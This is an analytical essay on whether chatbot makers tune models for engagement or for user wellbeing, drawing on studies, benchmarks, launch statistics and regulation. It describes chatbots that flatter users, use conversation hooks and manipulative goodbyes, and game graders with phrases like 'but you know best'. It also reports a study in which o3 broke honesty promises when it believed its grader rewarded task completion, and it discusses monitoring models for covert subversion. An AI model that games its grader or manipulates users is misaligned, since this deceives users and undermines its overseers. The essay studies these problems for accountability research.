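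Surveys take weeks, so OpenAI also uses automated checks on conversations. In one analysis, it looked for signs of exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of a person's relationships, obligations or wellbeing. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of this heightened emotional attachment. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was roughly 1.2 million people a week.

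OpenAI warned that the estimate could change substantially as its methods improved. An invented example shows why. Suppose that 1,000 people in a million are unhealthily attached, and that a classifier detects 800 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, or about 700 people, the estimate is 0.15%, but nearly half of the people flagged were flagged by mistake. A company could also lower the figure without helping anyone by narrowing its definition of attachment.

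OpenAI also tests how ChatGPT replies to people who seem too reliant on it. In this post, October's model scores 97%, up from 50% for August's. The system card's figures are one point higher for each model.

Mental health clinicians judged 42% fewer of the new model's replies undesirable than GPT-4o's, a smaller improvement than the 94% fall in the failure rate on the automated test. The two comparisons used different older models, which may explain some of the gap. But clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time across OpenAI's mental health tests. A score of 97% therefore shows that the model closely follows OpenAI's guidelines, not that clinicians would approve of 97% of its replies.

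Unlike the MIT questionnaires, this test is part of OpenAI's safety review before each launch, though OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant despite a slightly worse result. OpenAI also used the written guidelines on reliance that underlie the test to teach the model how to respond, but it didn't say that it used the test score itself as a reward.

A chatbot could game such a test by adding the right sentences. In one of OpenAI's sample replies, ChatGPT tells a user who prefers AI to people that it can't replace human connection, then ends by asking what makes talking to it feel easier. The question may be thoughtful, but it also invites the user to keep chatting. OpenAI estimated that its update had cut unsuitable replies by 80% in real conversations about reliance, but that doesn't show whether users became less attached.

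### Anthropic's search for weakened judgement

In a study that Anthropic published in January 2026, Sharma and colleagues examined users' ratings and also estimated how common potentially distorting conversations are. They call their measure "disempowerment potential" because they couldn't tell from a conversation alone what happened to the person. They analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and a stronger one graded the disempowerment potential of the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

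The severe cases were rare, according to Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the grader looked for | Example of a severe case | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Distorted value judgements | The user leaves moral decisions to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user has Claude make many of their decisions | 1 in 6,000 |
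| Attachment | The user's sense of identity depends on Claude | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance | The user says they can't function without Claude | 1 in 2,500 |

The study classifies attachment and reliance as risk factors, not as disempowerment. Their rates can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.15%, because Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted people. Suppose each Claude user has 20 conversations a week. If every conversation showing severe attachment came from a different person, a rate of 1 in 1,200 conversations would mean about 1.7% of users that week. If a few people accounted for most of those conversations, the share would be far lower.

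The researchers checked the grader against human labels, and over 95% of its grades were within one level of the human label. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a grader that labelled every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases.

#### Ratings at the time and afterwards

Users rated these conversations above average unless they had acted on Claude's advice. The lower ratings came from different conversations, in which users had often already expressed regret, for example after sending a message Claude had drafted for them. Anthropic describes this as a gap between how people see an exchange in the moment and how they experience it afterwards, but nobody asked the same users to rate the same conversation again later.

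A real follow-up would ask people weeks later whether they still endorsed what they had done. This would still miss some harm, because most of the people who seemed to have acted on a false belief still held it.

#### What Claude's constitution asks for

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published the same month, describes how the company wants the model to behave. Claude should not flatter people or try to increase engagement or reliance. It should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend who cares about us is engaging: we return to them because they add something to our lives, not out of compulsion. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For instance, someone who wants working code may not care to learn programming, but if someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should help them find other support too.

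Endorsement on reflection is a better standard than a thumbs up, but much harder to observe. Anthropic's study comes close to measuring it by counting expressions of regret, but regret is counted only if the user returns to the same conversation and mentions it. The study can't show what difference the constitution made, because the conversations took place a month before it was published. In a separate sample of rated conversations, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether that was because Claude had changed, its users had changed, or different people were leaving ratings.

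The constitution can shape the model directly, since Sharma and colleagues cite it as an example of the documents that developers now use to generate training data. Their measure of disempowerment is not known to serve as a target, launch test or training signal at Anthropic, though they recommend building reward models that take it into account.

They also found a way to game the measure. In their experiment with a reward model, another grader sometimes gave different verdicts on identical advice because one reply included a phrase like "but you know best". A model trained on that grader could learn to add the phrase while still making people's decisions for them.

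### Independent tests of attention-holding

Outside groups can't survey a company's users at random or read their conversations, but they can send prompts to its models. *DarkBench* (2025) tests for dark patterns, designs that manipulate people for a company's benefit. One of its categories, "user retention", covers attempts to make the user feel that the chatbot is a friend. The researchers sent 660 prompts to each of 14 models and had other language models judge the replies.

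Dark patterns appeared in 48% of the conversations on average. Sycophancy was the rarest, at 13%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had the highest rate for user retention, at 97%. The prompts were meant to provoke such behaviour, so these aren't rates for everyday use. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are a historical baseline. Each test consists of one prompt and one reply, so it can't detect clingy behaviour that appears only after a long conversation.

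Building Humane Technology, a Silicon Valley collective, released HumaneBench in November 2025. The benchmark's 800 prompts cover subjects such as body image, unhealthy attachment and strained relationships, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*. The testers gave the prompts to 15 models under three conditions: normal use, with instructions to put the user's wellbeing first, and with instructions to disregard it.

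ForkLog reported that the models behaved acceptably under normal conditions, but 67% turned harmful when told to ignore human interests. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 continued to behave acceptably. xAI's Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash tied for the lowest score on respecting users' attention and being honest, at −0.94, according to TechCrunch's *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human well-being*. Newer models have replaced most of these, so the ranking is of little use for judging today's chatbots.

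Companies do write instructions that, like these hostile ones, compete with a user's interests. For example, xAI told its companion Ani to be extremely jealous. A model that resists such an instruction protects users from the company that deploys it as well as from the model's own tendencies.

No public source shows that a chatbot company uses either benchmark as a target, a launch test or a training signal. A company that did could train its model on similar prompts and score well even if the model behaved differently in long conversations. Testing how a chatbot responds when a user tries to leave would reveal more. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six companion apps, which found that five responded to goodbyes with manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt. These messages increased engagement.

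The MIT Media Lab has since introduced another benchmark, ImpactBench, to cover both supportive behaviour and harmful patterns. *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* argues that existing benchmarks rarely capture either. Like the other two, ImpactBench can help compare models, but a good reply to a test prompt is only indirect evidence that people benefit.

### The standard OpenAI set for Sora

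OpenAI came closest to a numerical standard for wellbeing with a different product, Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos. When it launched in September 2025, Altman wrote that most users should feel, looking back over the previous six months, that using Sora had made their lives better. Otherwise, he wrote, OpenAI would make significant changes, and would discontinue the app if it couldn't fix the problem.

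This standard specifies a question, a period, a threshold and a consequence. OpenAI has published none of these for healthy engagement in ChatGPT. The standard was at least a stated goal for the product, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any survey results, and there is no public evidence that the standard determined a launch decision or was used in training.

The result would depend heavily on who counted as a user. Suppose 1,000 people start using an app and 300 are still there six months later. If 200 of those 300 say it improved their lives, the app passes with 67%. But if only 150 of the 700 who left would agree, the figure for all 1,000 is 35%, and the app fails. A company could pass by surveying only the people who stayed. The threshold also allows an app to make life worse for almost half of its users.

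People may also not know whether the app has been good for them, because they have to compare their lives with how the past six months would have gone without it. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the effect on ChatGPT users' loneliness became visible only after they gave up AI assistants for two weeks.

### Making wellbeing a launch test

A company could avoid much of this guesswork by running an A/B test and later surveying both groups, including people who had stopped using the chatbot. The main obstacle is the number of responses needed. By a standard calculation, each group would need about 1,570 responses for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, the size of the initial effect on loneliness in Zhao and colleagues' trial. Two versions of the same chatbot would probably differ by much less. Detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations would take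 about 39,000 responses per group, and at a 2% response rate, the company would have to survey about 2 million people for each version.

A company with a billion weekly users could do that, though most researchers could not. Waiting for the results would be harder, because the effects in these trials took weeks to appear and OpenAI has sometimes changed ChatGPT's tone twice in a month. OpenAI could still release updates on its usual schedule if it kept a small random group on the older version for several months, then used the comparison to decide whether to reverse a change.

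Using the survey as a training signal would be riskier. A company could train a reward model to predict from a conversation whether the user will later report being less lonely or more satisfied with life. But a survey answer given three months later is even harder to trace to a particular reply than a return visit is, and the chatbot might learn to persuade users that it was good for them.

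## What evidence could show which measure governs model tuning

OpenAI can truthfully say that it cares about people finishing their tasks and that it watches whether they return, because most improvements to a chatbot help with both. When an update makes answers more accurate, people complete more tasks, rate replies higher and come back more often. A company would ship that update whether it looked only at return visits or only at task completion.

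The two companies would act differently only when a change improved one measure and worsened the other. To learn which measure governs model tuning, an outsider needs either records of such conflicts or evidence from the training process, where engineers have to specify what they reward.

### Ranking the evidence

The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
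|---|---|---|
| Public statements | What the company is willing to promise | The company chooses the wording |
| Staff targets | What managers want employees to achieve | Staff can meet them without changing the model |
| Launch records | Which measure won when measures conflicted | They cover only the versions that engineers built and tested |
| Reward definitions and weights | What training pushed the model towards | Names and weights can mislead |
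| Retraining with one signal removed | What that signal did to the model | Other signals may have the same effect |

Public statements still have some value, because a specific promise is easier to disprove than a vague one. For example, "We do not optimize for time spent" is more useful than a commitment to healthy engagement.

An outsider would need the list of rewards, their weights and the data behind each reward model to interpret a reward definition. The data are easy to overlook, but without them a reward's name could mislead. For example, engineers could train a reward model to predict whether users return the next day and call its score "helpfulness".

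The strongest evidence comes from training the model twice, leaving one signal out of the second run and keeping everything else the same, then comparing the results. This measures the signal's effect on the model, regardless of what anyone intended. Meta came close to this with an experiment that tested three different weights for heart reactions.

Even retraining a model without one signal can understate that signal's influence if another signal rewards the same habit. In an invented example, a model trained on both thumbs ratings and choices between paired replies flatters users in 30% of its replies. The rate is 28% without the thumbs ratings, 27% without the paired choices, and 12% without either. Each signal seems to have little effect when removed alone, but together they account for 18 percentage points. Engineers would have to remove the signals both separately and together to find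 this out.

Retraining also reveals nothing about launch decisions, which can favour return visits even if no reward includes them.

### An invented launch log

Suppose a court obtains a company's records of 20 launch decisions. In each, the company compared a new version of its chatbot with the current one on return visits and task completion. In 14 cases, the company chose the version that did better on both measures, so those decisions don't show which measure it puts first. In the other six, one version did better on return visits and the other did better on task completion.

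| Launch | New version's return | New version's task completion | Company chose | Measure that won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1.2% | −0.4% | New version | Return |
| 7 | +0.8% | −0.5% | New version | Return |
| 9 | −0.6% | +0.9% | Current version | Return |
| 12 | +2.0% | −0.3% | New version | Return |
| 15 | +0.3% | −2.5% | Current version | Task completion |
| 18 | +0.9% | −0.8% | New version | Return |

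The version with better return won five times out of six. If the company had no preference between the measures, each conflict would be like a coin toss. Six tosses can come out in 64 equally likely ways. Return wins exactly five times in six of them and all six times in one, so:

Pr(return wins at least 5 of 6) = (6 + 1) / 64 = 7/64 ≈ 11%

An indifferent company would therefore match or exceed this result about one time in nine, which is too often to rule out chance. If return won 10 of 12 conflicts, the evidence would be much stronger:

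Pr(return wins at least 10 of 12) = (66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 79/4,096 ≈ 2%

If conflicts kept arising in 30% of launches, it would take about 40 launches to collect 12 of them.

Counting wins ignores the size of each change. Suppose the company gives the change in return a weight of w and the change in task completion a weight of 1 − w, and ships a version if the total is above zero. Any w between 60% and about 89% reproduces all six decisions. Equal weights reproduce every decision except launch 9. The company may therefore care only slightly more about return, which won so often partly because its gains tended to be larger than the losses in task completion.

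Other measures could also explain the pattern. If the versions with better return were also cheaper to run, managers may have chosen them for their cost. The log also omits versions that never reached an A/B test. If employees learn that managers always choose return, they may stop proposing anything that lowers it, and the conflicts will disappear from the log even though return has the most influence at that point.

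Only one conflict between the measures at OpenAI is well documented publicly, and in that case the company gave HH's good results with users more weight than its testers' doubts. A company with no preference between user results and testers' judgment would decide a single conflict that way half the time.

### How much a launch test can shape a model

Launch tests matter far less than training, according to an argument from information theory. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Choosing between two versions provides at most one bit, so the 20 launches in the invented log provide at most 20 bits.

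Ratings provide far more, even though they are noisy. If users pick the better-liked of two replies with probability p, each choice carries at most this many bits:

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

For p = 60%, this is about 0.03 bits. A million such choices carry up to about 29,000 bits, more than 1,000 times as much as the twenty yes-or-no decisions in the launch log. That is enough to teach a model detailed habits, such as which kinds of message to answer with praise, while the launch decisions contain too little information to specify them.

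This is a good reason to doubt that A/B tests alone could teach a chatbot to manipulate people. But it depends on the versions differing in small, arbitrary ways. If engineers have already trained the versions on ratings, the detailed habits exist before the test begins, and a single bit of information from the test can be enough to determine whether they reach the public.

If engineers reuse the winning version's training recipe, that one bit may also determine whether millions of ratings shape the next model.

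Choosing among 16 versions provides at most four bits however much the versions differ, so the number of bits doesn't measure the size of the effect either. If return rates follow a bell curve, the version with the highest rate will on average be about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. If flattery has a correlation of 0.5 with return rate across those versions, that version will also be about 0.9 standard deviations more flattering than average. This hardly matters when the versions are nearly identical, but it could matter a great deal when engineers trained them with different rewards.

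An investigator who saw only the rewards, or only the launch records, could therefore miss how the two work together.

### What outsiders can test

#### Comparing versions

Anyone with an account can send a chatbot the same prompts before and after an update. An auditor could then count flattery, hooks (endings designed to draw another message), and attempts to delay a user who says goodbye. Such an audit follows one product over time, whereas benchmarks mostly rank different companies' models.

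Comparing a chatbot's replies before and after an update needn't be expensive. If 10% of replies ended with a hook before the update and 7% did afterwards, about 1,350 independent replies from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The auditor has to save replies before the update, because companies retire old versions. The auditor should also test the consumer app, since its system prompt and memory can change how the same model behaves.

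It is harder to infer what caused a change in a chatbot's behavior. Training signals can leave recognizable traces, such as the needless goodbyes that Meta's chatbot learned from heart reactions. But hooks that encourage users to keep talking could come from a reward for longer conversations, thumbs ratings, or a line in the system prompt. An audit can therefore establish that ChatGPT now does more to keep people talking, but not which measure caused the change.

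#### User panels

Researchers could also recruit a few thousand users, record when and for how long they use the chatbot, and ask them whether they did what they came to do. After each update, the researchers could see which measures rose and which fell.

If return rose, task completion fell and the company kept the update, the researchers would have found a conflict without seeing any internal records. But they wouldn't learn about the versions the company rejected, or know whether its staff had seen the same results. When an update reaches everyone within two days, as HH did, no comparable group of users remains on the old version, so a holiday or a popular new feature could explain the change. Users of a competing chatbot would be a rough comparison group.

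#### Testing whether a model follows its grader

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, used a more ambitious method. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examines whether models act on what they think their grader will score highly. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's output, such as a reward model.

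A model that aims to please its grader behaves just like one that aims to help its users whenever the two want the same thing. So the researchers created a conflict:

1. They wrote two sets of false documents. In one of their tests, one set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set, so that the copies held opposite beliefs.
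3. They gave both copies the same task, in which the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest, and compared how often each copy broke it.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in reinforcement learning, before any safety training. For a late version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, which suggests the model had become much more sensitive to what it believed its grader rewarded.

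Researchers could adapt this to a consumer chatbot. One copy of the model would be given documents saying that graders reward replies that bring people back, while users want complete answers without hooks. A second copy would be given documents with those preferences swapped. If the first copy used far more hooks, the model would be following its graders' preferences over its users'.

That result wouldn't reveal what OpenAI's real graders reward, because the researchers would have planted the belief themselves. The unmodified model's behaviour might offer a clue. Before the extra training, the late version of o3 broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, so it may already have been acting on a similar belief. But both sets of documents pushed the earlier version's rate well below its original level. Højmark and colleagues suspect this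 happened because the documents made honesty more prominent in general. Documents about hooks could have a similar side effect.

The o3 tests covered coding and honesty in tasks, and the paper notes that a model may reason about graders there but rely on simpler ideas of user satisfaction in ordinary chat. The method also requires training the model further. Outsiders can do that with models whose parameters are public, but they would need OpenAI's cooperation for the model behind ChatGPT.

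### Who can demand the records

#### The Federal Trade Commission

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered seven companies to answer questions about AI companions. The seven included OpenAI, Meta and xAI, but not Microsoft or Anthropic. The FTC's template for the orders, *Order to File a Special Report*, defines a companion broadly enough to include ChatGPT. The definition covers programs that can simulate human-like communication by offering, for example, emotional support, professional advice or entertainment.

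Several of the FTC's questions match the roles that a metric can play.

| What a company must provide | Role it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Plans to make chat sessions longer or more frequent | Target |
| Standards for releasing each version, including metrics and thresholds | Launch test |
| Research on how the product affects use, including A/B tests | Launch test |
| How the company trained and fine-tuned its models | Training signal |

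The companies must also give monthly figures for daily and monthly users, and for minutes per session, per day and per month. They must report the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles of minutes, which would show whether a few heavy users account for most of the time. An official must swear to the answers.

The FTC also demands documents, including Slack messages, about employees' concerns over harmful effects. Its questions cover the period from January 2022 until a company has fully complied, so OpenAI's answer could include the warnings about HH but may exclude anything OpenAI did after it began showing adverts.

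Launch metrics therefore fall within the FTC's order, but the question about release standards appears under a heading on negative impacts, so a company might read it as limited to safety checks. The FTC didn't ask about reward signals by name, so a company could leave them out if it described its training vaguely, though a full description ought to include them.

The public may learn little from the answers. The FTC reports confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymously, so it could reveal that some companies used session length in launch decisions without saying whether OpenAI was one of them.

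#### Courts

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand documents relevant to the claims and question witnesses under oath. If a plaintiff argues that a company designed its chatbot to keep people hooked, the reward definitions and launch records for that model are plainly relevant, so the plaintiff can demand both. JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* counted 58 chatbot lawsuits.

Litigation is a slow and uneven source of evidence. A judge may dismiss the case before the parties exchange documents, the company may settle, and courts often let companies keep commercial secrets under seal. The documents would also concern the model that the plaintiff used, which the company may have replaced years earlier. Lawyers look for the most damaging messages, so trial exhibits are not a fair sample of launch decisions. An investigator would need the complete log of those decisions to calculate how often user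 return outweighed other measures.

#### State laws

American states have begun to regulate how chatbots hold people's attention. The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists 16 chatbot laws enacted as of late August. One of its categories, "user engagement optimization", covers rules against practices such as discouraging breaks or rewarding users for staying longer.

Washington's law requires operators of companion chatbots to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that draw minors into an emotional relationship with the chatbot or prolong one. These techniques include prompting a minor to return for emotional support and giving excessive praise, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips (2026). Washington's law and a similar one in Oregon take effect on 1 January 2027 (Mayer Brown, 2026).

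California's earlier law on companion chatbots has no comparable ban, according to Morgan Lewis (2026). However, Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the governor signed child-protection laws in September 2026 that include limits on chatbot sessions.

Washington's provisions govern what a chatbot does, not which measure the company used to train or choose it. An operator could reward return visits in training and still comply, as long as its chatbot avoided the forbidden techniques with minors. The law also excludes some general virtual assistants, according to Hunton, so it may not apply to every use of a product like ChatGPT.

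Such laws could still produce evidence. Washington lets private individuals sue, and a plaintiff could then demand internal documents. Some bills in the tracker also require independent audits. An auditor who had to explain why a chatbot praised minors excessively would have good reason to ask what its training had rewarded, although a law could define the audit too narrowly to cover training.

### Evaluators inside the companies

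Since autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have let some outside researchers work with their internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company gave employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements the company signed the following month with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

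These researchers are much closer to the training process than any regulator, but their assignments mostly concern the danger that a model will escape human control. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms at OpenAI in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Assignment | Closest it comes to product metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Whether training rewards such behaviour |
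| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Access to examples and records from that run |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Tests for deception and manipulation |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Possible signs of unwanted habits |

User ratings, return visits and A/B tests don't appear in any of these assignments. Apollo's comes closest to a review of reward signals. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, and one of their four questions is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their own alignment or human control. They will see relevant training data and records of changes to training. If those included a reward for session length, they might well notice it, but it would be relevant to their question about incentives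 only if it encouraged subversion.

OpenAI has also invited assessors to ask whether its training methods reward deception (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That question could cover user ratings, since Williams and colleagues found that training for simulated users' approval can teach a chatbot to lie. It would probably not cover a reward that made people return more often without making the model lie.

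GovAI, an AI policy research group, makes the same omission as OpenAI. Its proposal *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that such assessments cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls on those agents, and model alignment, but it doesn't include product metrics in that minimum.

#### Limits on access and publication

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the evaluators at OpenAI also lack access to the company's internal Slack, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale. Slack is one of the most useful sources for this purpose. Staff discussed the sycophancy of HH there, and employees with access to it described Turley's Code Orange message to reporters. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees the company hasn't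 approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Evaluators can't publish everything they see, either. In its six-week project, Transluce may not report results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask it to remove other non-public information, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A company would want to remove reward weights too, because they are commercial secrets.

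Some of the terms could still help test a claim about time spent. Apollo can publish what employees say only if it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it, but Apollo may reveal when OpenAI refuses to attest. Transluce will publish which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined. So if OpenAI widened an assignment to include product metrics, an evaluator could ask OpenAI to attest that no reward uses session length, and the public would learn something even if OpenAI refused.

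### What would refute or support OpenAI's claim

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it doesn't measure ChatGPT's success by time spent, and in January 2026 that it doesn't optimize for time spent. Staff targets would mainly help test the first claim, while launch records and training rewards would test the second more directly.

| Evidence | Would refute | Would support |
|---|---|---|
| Staff targets | A goal or bonus based on minutes of use | A complete list of goals, none based on time |
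| Launch records | Longer sessions usually winning when return and task completion were worse | Longer sessions usually losing such conflicts |
| Reward definitions | A reward for session length, or for a prediction of it | Complete definitions, including the data behind each reward model, with no measure of time |

The claims are easier to refute than to support. One authentic document setting a current goal for minutes per user would disprove the August claim. To prove that no such goal ever existed, OpenAI would have to give an independent investigator its full records and let the investigator decide which ones mattered.

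Retraining could show that some other reward, such as thumbs ratings, makes sessions longer. That side effect alone wouldn't refute either claim, but it would be evidence against the January pledge if OpenAI's staff knew about it and kept the reward for that reason.

Both claims would have much stronger support if OpenAI kept an update because the updated model completed more tasks, even though minutes and return visits had both fallen in testing. A fall in average minutes alone would be weak support. A rise wouldn't refute either claim, and neither would the discovery that OpenAI records minutes.

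Launch records might instead show that OpenAI favored daily return over task completion nearly every time the two conflicted. Both claims about time could still be true, but OpenAI could no longer credibly say that it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for.
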